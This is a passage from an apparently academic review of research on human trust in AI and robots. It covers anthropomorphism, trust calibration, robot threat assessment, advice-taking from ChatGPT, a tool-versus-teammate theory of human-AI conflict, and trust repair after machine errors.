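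Whether a tendency to trust machines does any harm depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose Dan follows a machine's yes-or-no answers 90 times in 100 and Eve follows them 50 times in 100, and neither can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, Dan will typically get 74 answers right and Eve 50. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, Dan will typically get 42 right and Eve still 50. A researcher who knows only that Dan trusts machines more than Eve can't tell which of them will do better. To link a trait to overtrust, a study would have to measure the trait, vary the machine's accuracy, and count separately how often people follow right and wrong answers.

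The traits that help people tell good answers from bad may be quite different. Researchers have suggested attentional control, spatial ability and experience with computer games. Age may matter too. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* cites studies in which older adults calibrated their trust in decision aids better than younger adults did, and were less swayed by a picture of a human expert on the screen. The second finding is relevant here because the picture is a humanlike cue that has nothing to do with accuracy. The same review reports that Mexicans are more likely than Americans to trust automated decision aids, but this finding doesn't show whether that trust was warranted.

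Personality, broadly defined, has predicted trust in machines poorly. A 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that people's characteristics were only weakly related to their trust in robots, although few studies had measured them. A later meta-analysis, on automation other than robots, found a moderate relation. One study linked extraversion to trust in robots, but another failed to replicate the result. Attitudes to technology may predict trust better. That would fit the finding that questions about AI predict reactions to a chatbot better than the IDAQ predicts reactions to robots.

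Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, examined personality and the perfect automation schema. They showed 316 people a two-minute video of a security robot with the authority and means to harm a person, then asked how far they trusted it and whether they wanted such robots in public and military use. This design can show who trusts the robot more, but not who trusts it too much, because one short video gives viewers little chance to match their trust to a record of right and wrong decisions. Basappa, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences as Cognitive Drivers*, consider aversion to AI teammates as well as trust in them.

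### Robots that measure and robots that judge people

Someone might trust a robot to detect explosives but not to decide whether a stranger looks aggressive. The Robot Threat Assessment scale (RoTA), which Gerald Matthews and three co-authors introduced in 2019, measures these two kinds of trust separately. Respondents read 20 short military and security scenarios. In ten, the robot relies on physical measurements, such as traces of chemicals or the heat of people inside a building, and in the other ten it makes a psychological judgement, such as whether a face shows aggression or a voice shows anxiety. Respondents rate how far the robot in each scenario is making a psychological judgement, how confident they are that it is correct, and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation.

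In the 2019 study, people trusted physical measurements more than psychological assessments. Those who expected automation to be nearly perfect trusted both more. Those with negative attitudes to robots trusted the psychological assessments less, even after the researchers controlled for expectations of automation. Answers to the physical and psychological scenarios formed two separate but correlated groups, and Matthews and colleagues infer that people use a tool model for the physical scenarios and a teammate model for the psychological ones.

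The evidence for that structure was weak at first. The HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* (2025) entry notes that the analysis that found the two groups used only the question about confidence, and that the test meant to confirm them used the same respondents. Reusing respondents makes the test less convincing, because a pattern will usually fit the data that suggested it. The 2019 paper also did not test whether the scale predicts anything else.

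In a later experiment, each of 118 students played a soldier travelling ahead of a convoy through a simulated town, with a robot partner that reported by text. They stopped at 24 scenes, some with tidy buildings and calm people, others with broken windows, abandoned bags and angry gestures. At each stop, the robot classified the scene as safe or threatening and explained why. Half the students always received physical explanations, such as a thermal reading that suggested fire. The other half received psychological ones, such as a facial temperature that suggested stress. The students rated their confidence in the robot and their willingness to act on its recommendations.

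Average trust was about the same for both robots, roughly 3.5 out of 5. Traits mattered more for the robot that judged people. The table shows how strongly some measures taken before the task correlated with trust.

| Measure taken beforehand | Robot that took physical measurements | Robot that judged people |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in robots' psychological judgements (RoTA) | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Confidence in robots' physical measurements (RoTA) | 0.11 | 0.45 |
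| Intention to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| All-or-none belief about automation | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Dislike of interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |

The difference between the two robots was statistically reliable for the first three measures but not for the last two. Five of the trait measures together accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in trust, and letting their effects differ between the robots accounted for another 12 per cent.

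Matthews and colleagues cite the first row as support for their distinction, since confidence in psychological judgements predicted trust only in the robot that made them. The second row fits less well, because confidence in physical measurements also predicted trust only in the robot that made psychological judgements, not in the one that took the measurements. The two confidence scores also correlated at 0.69. A simpler explanation is that people vary in their general confidence in security robots, and that this matters more when the robot's evidence is doubtful than when it is a physical measurement.

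The students' trust averaged about 4 when the robot's verdict matched the visible signs of danger and about 2.5 when it didn't. Nobody told them whether the robot had been right, and the analysis covered their ratings, not the accuracy of their decisions, so it's unclear whether their trust was as reasonable as it looks. A student who believed the robot's warning about a quiet street may have been gullible, or may have made good use of sensors that could detect dangers she couldn't see.

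The experiment didn't measure anthropomorphism either. Its closest measure was a question at each scene about how far the robot was making a psychological judgement. Answers correlated 0.50 with trust in the robot that judged people and 0.09 with trust in the other. Someone who doubts that a thermal camera can detect hostile intent has reason to give low ratings for both psychological judgement and trust, whatever they think about the minds of robots, so the higher correlation doesn't establish that seeing a mind in the robot raised trust in it.

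### How people talk to a synthetic pilot

Asking people for ratings interrupts their work, and they may not know their own attitudes well. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues tried to measure anthropomorphism from what people typed to a machine teammate. The 44 participants worked in pairs, as navigator and photographer of a simulated drone. They were told that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. From the second mission on, the pilot sometimes gave wrong information or took a wrong action, and in the last mission it came under a staged cyberattack.

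Two observers coded the chat as it happened. They counted a message as personifying if it called the pilot "he" or "she", asked what it felt, or included courtesies such as "please" and "sorry". They counted it as objectifying if it called the pilot "it" or "synthetic agent". The observers agreed well on objectifying messages but only moderately on personifying ones.

Crews seemed to personify the pilot less and objectify it more as the missions went on, but talk of both kinds jumped during the cyberattack. The photographers, who worked most closely with the pilot, trusted it less after the second session than after the first. Cohen and colleagues suggest the crews were calibrating their view of the pilot and came to see it more as a tool.

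The statistics give that reading little support. The overall tests found no reliable change across missions in either kind of talk. The trends come from comparing missions in pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons. Ten missions make 45 pairs, so about two would look significant by chance for each kind of talk. The crews also became worse at overcoming the pilot's failures over the same period. Trusting a pilot less when it keeps failing is an improvement, but if the crews' trust had become better calibrated, we might expect them to have caught more of its errors.

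A further 2026 analysis of 44 people in the same kind of crew undermines the personifying half of the measure, because personifying talk was unrelated to how far people trusted the pilot or saw it as human. Objectifying talk was associated with trusting the pilot less and seeing it as less human. Neither kind of talk was related to the team's performance. The proposed explanation is that people personify a machine to make communication easier, which is close to the habit theory. Objectifying talk, such as calling the pilot "the synthetic agent", is less likely to be a habit.

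### Following a search robot's advice

Another experiment, from 2023, compared how people felt about a robot with how much they relied on it. Sixty-six people directed the robot through a simulated collapsed hotel, while an experimenter secretly controlled parts of its behaviour. When the robot found a survivor, it recommended one of three medical resources, and the participant decided which to send. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time and wrong about the same survivors for every participant. The researchers measured people's general readiness to trust automation before the mission, and afterwards measured how much they trusted this robot and how human it seemed. They counted reliance as the share of recommendations that people followed.

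Six groups received the robot's advice as text, graphics or both, with or without information about how confident the robot was. In two of the groups without confidence information, the link between trust and reliance depended on how human the robot seemed. In one of these, which saw both text and graphics, people who saw the robot as relatively human followed about 11 percentage points more of its advice for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, while those who saw it as machinelike followed about 11 percentage points less. The researchers suggest that people who see a robot as human use their general impression of it as a shortcut and scrutinise each recommendation less.

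In the group that read text with confidence information, people who were readier to trust automation in general trusted this robot more if they saw it as machinelike, but less if they saw it as human. Perhaps those who saw it as human took its expressions of doubt as a colleague's honest warning, in which case their lower trust would be well calibrated.

These explanations rest on very little data. Each group had between 9 and 13 people, and in a group of nine, one or two unusual people can reverse a slope. The researchers ran 18 tests and accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false positive in each. Five tests were significant at that level, while chance alone would produce about two.

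The researchers also knew which recommendations were wrong, so they could have measured calibration directly, but they analysed only the total share of recommendations that people followed. Everyone judged the robot's humanlikeness after working with it, so following good advice may have made the robot seem more human.

### Attributing consciousness and taking advice

Studies of chatbots have much larger samples. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans in 2023 whether ChatGPT could be conscious, and two-thirds thought it had at least some capacity for consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think this. Colombatto concluded that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

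That claim is too strong, because the answers ran from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, and anyone who chose 2 or more was counted as seeing some consciousness. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 Americans a year later, in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. There, 57 per cent chose 2 or more, but half of the sample answered 6 or lower. Most people left the possibility open, and a minority gave high ratings.

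In the later study, seeing consciousness in ChatGPT was associated with using social AI, such as the companion app Replika, but not with using ordinary chatbots once the analysis took social AI use into account. Companion apps may persuade people that chatbots are conscious, or people who already think so may be drawn to the apps. Colombatto and colleagues cite some evidence that exposure has an effect. In an experiment by Jacobs and others, reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to see more mental capacities in it, though how much more depended on their general tendency to anthropomorphise.

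The 2025 study mainly tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT take its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier. In a separate task, participants rated ChatGPT on ten capacities linked to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten linked to experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure. The ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

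People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data favoured no link over a positive one by about 50 to 1. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Those who credited it with more experience, such as emotion, took it somewhat less often, though this result was only just significant by a conventional test (p = 0.042). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and emotion as a sign that a system is volatile or biased. They also point out that a capacity for emotion might count in ChatGPT's favour if the advice were about a relationship rather than a fact such as the population of Colombia.

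People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, though they didn't rely on it more. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that seeing a conscious mind in a chatbot makes people rely on it. Stated trust still has some value, since trust in the advice on this particular task correlated 0.58 with taking it. But stated trust can be related to a trait when reliance is not, so studies that only collect ratings, like the one with the convoy robot, may be wrong about who relies on machines too much.

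Even this study can't show that people who see intelligence in ChatGPT overtrust it, because following its advice too much or too little did not lower participants' scores. They were right 62.7 per cent of the time before they saw the advice, and the advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time. The questions had two options, so when a participant and ChatGPT disagreed, each was right about half the time. Someone who always followed ChatGPT would therefore have scored almost exactly the same as someone who never did.

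People could have improved their scores only by recognising when advice that contradicted them was right, and they hardly managed to. They changed their answers in 58 per cent of disagreements and finished with 63.1 per cent correct, which was not a reliable improvement. These averages imply that they accepted right advice only about 3 percentage points more often than wrong advice. People who happened to receive more accurate advice did not accept more of it. The task never revealed the correct answers, so participants had little basis for judging the advice. A real chatbot would probably have done much better on country populations, so many participants may have been relying on a sensible belief about ChatGPT's accuracy that did not hold for the advice the researchers gave them.

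### Students who distrust AI and use it anyway

Reliance can also differ from trust for reasons unrelated to minds or accuracy. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. Some explanations were wrong, and some were mislabeled, with a human's explanation presented as an AI's or the reverse.

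The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because experts know the subject and where learners struggle. But they avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They said AI tended to make things up and was bad at mathematics, but they still used it constantly, and one admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". They used it because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them for asking a stupid question.

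Eight volunteers from one field can't show how common this is, and their reliance was self-reported. Pal and colleagues go further than their data when they suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently, since stated trust and advice taking correlated at 0.58 in the ChatGPT experiment. "Reliance" also means different things in the two studies. The students chose whom to ask, while the participants in the ChatGPT experiment chose whether to accept an answer they had been given. A student who turns to an AI every night but checks each formula relies on it heavily in the first sense and cautiously in the second.

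Still, the interviews suggest that seeing a machine as human could reduce its use. These students went to AI partly because it didn't feel like being watched by a person. Someone who readily sees a mind in a chatbot might feel some of the embarrassment they would feel in front of a person, and so ask it less, though the interviews didn't test this.

### Trusting all teammates alike

Many teams will include several machines of unequal quality, and people can fail to distinguish between them. In *The impact of embodiment on trust calibration and performance*, Krüger describes system-wide trust, in which a person trusts all teammates equally, as common in teams that include automated aids. The alternative is component-specific trust, in which a person trusts each teammate according to its ability. If one AI is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, a person who expects both to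 be right 75 per cent of the time undertrusts the first and overtrusts the second. Because her average trust is accurate, a questionnaire about "the AI system" would not reveal either error.

People also differ in how one agent affects their trust in another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang of how people judged one artificial agent in the presence of another. Some people showed assimilation, in which their trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. Others showed contrast, in which a poor agent made the other look better, and some showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast. Unlike a general readiness to trust, either bias is almost by definition a miscalibration, because the quality of one agent is normally weak evidence of the quality of another. Chung and Yang call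 their approach exploratory, and it is not yet known whether the same person shows the same bias from one team to the next, as a lasting trait would require.

Dispositional anthropomorphism might protect people from this mistake, because someone who thinks of two AIs as separate characters, rather than as "the computer", has a reason to judge each one's reliability separately. Krüger planned an experiment on whether the AIs' design could have a similar effect. In it, 66 people would search for targets in virtual reality alongside three AIs without bodies, three humanoid robots or three humans. The hypothesis is that bodies help people tell the AIs apart and so trust each one appropriately. If that is correct, a humanlike design could improve calibration by making it easier to remember which machine is often wrong.

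## A theory of conflict based on seeing the machine as a tool or a teammate

Few researchers who study how traits relate to trust in machines have looked at what happens when a person and a machine disagree. In July 2026, Matthews and colleagues published a theory of these disagreements in which people picture an AI system either as an advanced tool or as a humanlike teammate. Someone who pictures a tool treats a disagreement as a technical problem, while someone who pictures a teammate may take it personally.

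### From design and disposition to conflict

A mental model is a simplified idea of how something works, which people use to explain and predict its behavior. People with a tool model see an AI as an instrument that turns data into answers, while people with a teammate model think it has beliefs and intentions and wants something for the team or for itself.

According to the theory, a machine's design and a person's disposition together activate either the tool model or the teammate model. A humanlike voice or body encourages the teammate model, as does "inner speech", in which a robot reasons aloud while it works through a problem. Numerical displays encourage the tool model. But someone who readily anthropomorphises machines may treat one with a plain display as a teammate, and a software developer may think of even a very talkative assistant as a tool.

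People need only performance trust when they see the machine as a tool, but they also need relationship trust when they see it as a teammate, because a competent colleague may still be dishonest or selfish. Matthews and colleagues describe a study in which delivery drivers thought AI managers were less benevolent than human ones. Lower perceived benevolence was associated with lower trust, even after the researchers controlled for how able and honest the managers seemed.

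Whether people see a machine as a tool or a teammate also affects how they reason about it. With a tool, they apply a stated method to well-defined evidence, as when a company checks an email for signs of fraud such as bad grammar and a forged sender address. With a teammate, they are more likely to use narrative reasoning, which explains events through characters, causes and a sequence in time, and so to look for the AI's motives. A parole board uses narrative reasoning when it imagines a prisoner going home to a supportive family or returning to crime with drug dealers he met in prison.

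Experiments on labels support the start of this chain. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 American students read a text about an AI joining their team that called the AI either a "tool" or a "teammate". The word "teammate" led them to see more agency and capacity for experience in the AI, and those who saw more of a mind in it tended to trust it more. But after the researchers adjusted for how much of a mind students saw in the AI, the "teammate" label made it seem less useful and harder to deal with. In a separate survey of 751 workers who used AI at least weekly, those who already saw it as a teammate had a higher opinion of it.

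An employer who calls an AI a teammate may therefore not get the benefits that go with employees seeing it as one. Alexandra Harris-Watson, who led the research, warns in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026) that the term could make people feel devalued by their organisation. However, the students only imagined working with the AI, and it never disagreed with them.

### Disagreements about how to weigh evidence

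Matthews and colleagues use the Brunswik Lens Model to explain technical disagreements. The psychologist Egon Brunswik started from the fact that people often have to use cues to infer what they can't observe, such as whether a stranger is dangerous. In the model, a person gives each cue a weight, multiplies the cue's value by that weight and adds up the results. Researchers can work out these weights from a series of the person's judgements, then compare them with the weights that would have best predicted the truth.

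Suppose a guard and an AI assess a parked van using two cues, each scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (alarming). The van looks ordinary, so its appearance scores 0.2, but a sensor has picked up traces of explosives, which score 0.9. Each raises the alarm if the weighted sum of the scores is above 0.5.

| Weights | Appearance (0.2) | Sensor (0.9) | Weighted sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 | No |
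| AI's | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62 | Yes |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.11 + 0.405 = 0.515 | Yes |
| True | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 | Yes |

The guard and the AI agree on the facts but disagree because the guard gives the sensor half as much weight. Researchers call showing each of them the other's weights cognitive feedback. With it, they could discuss how reliable the sensor has been, or compromise by averaging their weights. Averaging gives a result of 0.515, which is on the same side of the threshold as the result from the true weights.

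Averaging works here because the guard relies too much on appearance and the AI too little, so their errors partly cancel out. But averaging can also make a good judgement worse. If the true weights were 0.8 for appearance and 0.2 for the sensor, the correct sum would be 0.34, so the guard would be right not to raise the alarm and averaging would give the wrong answer. Where evidence about past vans exists, it is therefore a better guide than the midpoint.

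People seem able to combine evidence in roughly this way. Matthews and colleagues taught participants how strongly various cues predicted a threat, then asked them to judge human figures using what they could see and what a human or AI partner reported. Participants weighted both sources fairly sensibly, but they gave too little weight to some reported cues, including signs of aggression that only a sensor could detect.

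### Disagreements about who is in charge

The guard might see the same dispute differently. She has run the checkpoint for ten years, and the AI has just announced over a loudspeaker that her assessment is wrong. She concludes that the robot is overruling her, and perhaps that it wants her job. The argument is now more about her standing than about the sensor's reliability.

Averaging the scores can't settle this conflict, because there is no midpoint between seeing the AI as overruling the guard and seeing it as reporting a sensor reading. Averaging could even make the conflict worse, because the compromise score of 0.515 raises the alarm, as the AI recommended, and the guard would see that as another defeat.

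Matthews and colleagues think resolving such a dispute requires a conversation in which each side takes the other's point of view, and enough relationship trust for the guard to believe the AI is acting in good faith. They also suggest that machines should acknowledge a subordinate role. They cite an air traffic control simulation in which people were more likely to accept recommendations from artificial agents that were more humanlike and lower in rank. A clear rule about who makes the final decision might help the guard as much as any conversation, since her complaint is about authority.

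Narrative disputes can be impersonal. Intelligence analysts often have to choose between competing accounts of what a foreign government intends, and they have methods for it, such as assigning someone to argue the opposite case. An analyst could use these methods on an AI's account while still seeing the AI as a tool. But the dispute may turn personal if the account offends the analyst's beliefs. Matthews and colleagues imagine an AI that works for a country hostile to the United States. If it concluded that American intentions were benign, its human colleagues might think it disloyal.

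### How teaming breaks down

People can go wrong by using an AI that is capable of discussion as if it were a simple tool. A guard who treats the AI as an alarm that either rings or doesn't will never ask it why it flagged the van. She may rely on its readings but misunderstand what it is trying to do, and Matthews and colleagues expect her trust to suffer. Someone who expects a tool may also be annoyed when an AI attempts friendly conversation.

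People who see an AI as a teammate can also see it as hostile. Someone who dislikes robots, for example, may believe that the AI wants to dominate the team. That person may talk to it often, but talking won't help if every explanation sounds like an excuse. A driver who distrusts his employer might think that an AI is prompting him to make mistakes so that the company has a reason to fire him. If he saw the AI as a tool, he would be more likely to blame bad design for the prompts.

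In the remaining case, overtrust, the person thinks so highly of the AI that she never voices disagreement. The guard notices that the van belongs to the local baker but says nothing, because she assumes the AI has thought of that. Such a team looks harmonious but doesn't correct its errors.

The most direct evidence on this last risk comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to find the errors in up to five documents. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same whichever label they carried. Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no reliable effect on any main outcome.

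It did have an effect on managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. When these managers thought that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents, their accuracy score was 7 points lower than with the AI tool, a fall of about 16 per cent from 44 out of 100. They also took less responsibility for the documents and assigned more to the AI. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a manager in the research who worked with an AI agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

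This finding is tentative because only 23 per cent of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. If the share was similar in the experiment, each version had only about 60 of them. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which might justify checking its work less. But the human Alex had been there just as long, and accuracy did not fall in that version, so time on the team is probably not the whole explanation. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors with an "AI employee", but leaves out that there was no reliable effect across all the managers.

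These managers also did not simply believe ALEX-3, since they asked for a second review 44 per cent more often than managers with the AI tool, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They seem to have passed the checking on to someone else, whereas under the theory, people who overtrust a teammate should accept its work uncritically. Chen and colleagues' companion video did not make people rely more on the AI, which also gives little support to that prediction.

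### The theory's predictions and weaknesses

Matthews and colleagues expect a person's attitude to the AI to matter as well as the model. Their main predictions are as follows.

| Model | Attitude to the AI | Trust | Reasoning | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Positive | High performance trust | Formal | Little |
| Tool | Negative | Low performance trust | Formal | Disagreement over analysis |
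| Teammate | Positive | High relationship trust | Narrative | Little |
| Teammate | Negative | Low relationship trust | Narrative | Personal disagreement |

Part of the theory is true almost by definition, because a negative attitude to an AI already includes distrust. The riskier prediction is that, among people who dislike an AI, those who see it as a teammate will complain about its motives, while those who see it as a tool will complain about its methods. If both groups complained about the same things, that would be evidence against the theory. "Little conflict" is also ambiguous, since a team may agree with an AI either because it is right or because nobody dares to contradict it.

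Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary. They consider the part about tools a fairly straightforward extension of older research on automation, but admit that evidence is lacking on how seeing the machine as a teammate shapes reasoning and conflict. Much of their evidence comes from military and security work, where people may be unusually alert to threats and to rank, so conflict between a nurse and a medical AI, for example, might be different.

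Matthews and colleagues also give two accounts of how people react to errors by a machine they see as a tool, and the accounts are hard to reconcile. They say that these people expect near-perfection, so even occasional failures damage their trust. But to explain why conversation with a robot harmed cooperation in their own threat-assessment experiment, they suggest that participants in the comparison groups saw the robot as a tool and so made allowances for its mistakes. If seeing a machine as a tool can have either effect, the theory needs to specify when each happens.

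The tool and teammate models may be too few. A sympathetic AI health adviser and a hard-driving AI manager are both humanlike, but people would probably quarrel with them over different things. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that thinking an AI could feel changed people's reactions more, on average, than thinking it could act independently. The teammate model combines these two beliefs. Wiles and colleagues found that managers did not treat an "AI employee" like a human employee, which suggests that people may have a separate category for such systems.

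People may also use both models at once or move between them. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge workers who approach AI systems as tools but interact with them much as they would with people. This fits Nass and Moon's idea that social behaviour towards machines is a habit. It also complicates the theory, because someone who sincerely regards an AI as a tool might still get annoyed when it contradicts her. People's models may also change over time. A decision aid might come to seem like a colleague as it refers to past work with the user, or stop seeming human after a clumsy remark. A study of chat records found that users' language shifts during a conversation.

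Matthews and colleagues do not know how stable the models are, and they concede that the theory would be very hard to test if the models changed often. The models are already hard to measure. One questionnaire on how much a machine resembles a teammate includes questions about its ability to act independently, so a delivery vehicle that plans its own route could score highly even among people who see it only as a vehicle.

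### Whether to design AI as a tool or a teammate

Designers were arguing about whether computers should be tools or teammates long before this theory. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the argument to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted it to extend people's abilities.

The best-known advocate of seeing machines as tools today is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. He treats automation and human control as separate, so a system can have a lot of both, though people often assume that more automation must mean less control. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) gives digital cameras and surgical robots as examples of what he calls "supertools". A camera can set its own focus and exposure, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Because such devices are predictable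 and controllable, people can take responsibility for what they do with them.

According to the University of Maryland Human-Computer Interaction Lab's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman also thinks that imitating human behaviour and building useful applications are both valuable goals of AI research, but that designers go astray when they apply lessons from the first to the second. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*, he calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy, and cites stock market crashes, missile failures and fatal accidents with self-driving cars. These are good reasons to keep people in control, but weaker reasons to avoid giving machines a humanlike manner, because a trading program can crash a market even if nobody sees it as a colleague.

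The argument for treating machines as teammates is that some work is too complex and uncertain for a person to specify in advance, so the machine has to ask questions, explain itself and adapt. Matthews and colleagues cite a simulated mission in which US Air Force pilots collaborated better with an automated partner that expressed good intentions. In *Cracking the Case Together* (2026), people who saw an AI as a teammate while solving a mystery felt that the team was more cohesive, and their conversations with the AI were more collaborative. But the good conversations may have made the AI seem like a teammate, rather than the other way around, and a pleasant conversation doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

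People who see AI as a tool and those who see it as a teammate disagree less about control than their slogans suggest. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* quotes Karen Panetta of Tufts University, who considers it essential for people to partner with AI but would not let it make decisions without them. In the same article, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington objects to the word "partner" because it anthropomorphises a machine that has no feelings to consider. A designer can make an AI act like a colleague without giving it the same authority, and the air traffic control simulation suggests that people may take advice best from such a machine. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the similar idea of a "sidekick", which does some work itself and helps people with the rest.

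Matthews and colleagues do not favor either view, and say their theory is not ready to support specific design recommendations. Their general advice is to decide early which model users should have, then make the design, instructions and training consistent with it.

### Training people according to the model they adopt

Because disposition also matters, Matthews and colleagues suggest that people who tend to use an unsuitable model may need personalised training. Someone who treats every AI as a tool might practise asking a conversational one for its reasons. Someone who suspects the AI's motives might learn how it reaches its recommendations and what authority it has. Someone who defers to the AI could work through cases in which it is confidently wrong.

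Matthews and colleagues report no test of this personalised training, and deciding who needs which kind would be hard. People's general tendency to see machines as human explains little of how they see a particular machine, as the IDAQ's results with robot pets showed. Asking people directly may not work either, because Matthews and colleagues note that people have limited awareness of their own mental models. Showing everyone a sample of the AI's right and wrong answers and letting them practise telling the two apart would be simpler. Personalised training would be worth the extra effort only if it worked better than this.

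Another proposal is to let users choose whether the AI behaves as a tool or a teammate. Matthews and colleagues expect this to make the system more pleasant to use and possibly improve calibration. But a user who defers to humanlike machines might well choose the teammate, and then accept errors that she would have questioned in a tool. A fair trial would give some users the version they prefer and others the version they don't, and compare the two groups' calibration.

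## Experiments on errors, apologies and the recovery of trust

When a machine makes a mistake, a person with calibrated trust lowers that trust by as much as the mistake warrants, which depends on the machine's record. Suppose someone estimates a machine's reliability by the share of its answers that were right, so that an apology has no effect on her estimate. One more error lowers the estimate from 90 per cent to 82 if she has seen the machine get 9 out of 10 answers right, but only to 89 if she has seen it get 90 out of 100 right.

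Errors don't always reduce trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people react to chatbots' false statements, 49 per cent of participants said their trust was unchanged, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Those who reported no change may have been stubborn or already expected errors. Some of those who lost a lot of trust hadn't known that chatbots make things up until the survey showed them an example.

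People can also lose too much trust in a machine that makes errors, or lose trust in one that makes none. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones. One drone identified targets correctly 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Participants who knew this checked the faulty drone most, but they also checked the perfect drones more often than participants whose four drones were all perfect. The researchers distinguish trust repair, which raises trust that is too low, from dampening, which lowers trust that is too high. By that standard, an apology that restores trust is an improvement only if trust had fallen too far.

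### Trust resilience in humanlike advisers

The idea that people forgive humanlike machines more easily owes much to three experiments in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, which the researchers called trust resilience, and the effect was larger when uncertainty was greater. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

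Resilient trust is useful when a good machine makes a rare mistake and people might otherwise stop using it. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so trust should have fallen. As with the self-driving car named Iris, higher trust in the humanlike version doesn't show which level of trust was right. People may have failed to update their view of the avatar, or given up on the computer too quickly.

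A later replication casts doubt on the effect itself. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct recommendations fell in stages from 100 per cent to 67.5, 50 and finally 0. Trust declined differently across the four agents, but there was little evidence of resilience for any of them. In the last stage, resilience would have meant failing to learn from the errors, since every recommendation was wrong. However, each participant worked with all four agents, so seeing one get worse may have led them to expect the same of the others.

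In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) measured calibration directly. Students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and classified 96 ships, with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. Its voice stayed flat, rose and fell at random, or rose on whichever part of the answer was wrong, as a person's voice does when unsure.

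The measure of calibration, d′, compares how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice, and is zero if they accept both equally often. Students who heard the informative voice averaged 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random inflections. For someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 2.1 means accepting about 85 per cent of right advice and 15 per cent of wrong advice, while a score of 4.54 means accepting about 99 per cent of right advice and 1 per cent of wrong advice.

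The random inflections made SAM seem more human than the monotone did, but they didn't improve calibration. The robot's face made no difference either, though this is a weaker test because students who saw only one version didn't rate the face as more human than the lens. The informative voice had advantages that real systems lack, because it sounded unsure exactly when SAM was wrong and the researchers had trained students to recognise the inflections. Still, the contrast between the two inflected voices is convincing evidence that sounding human improved calibration only when the inflections helped people tell which answers to doubt.

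### One error by "Paul" or "PR-5"

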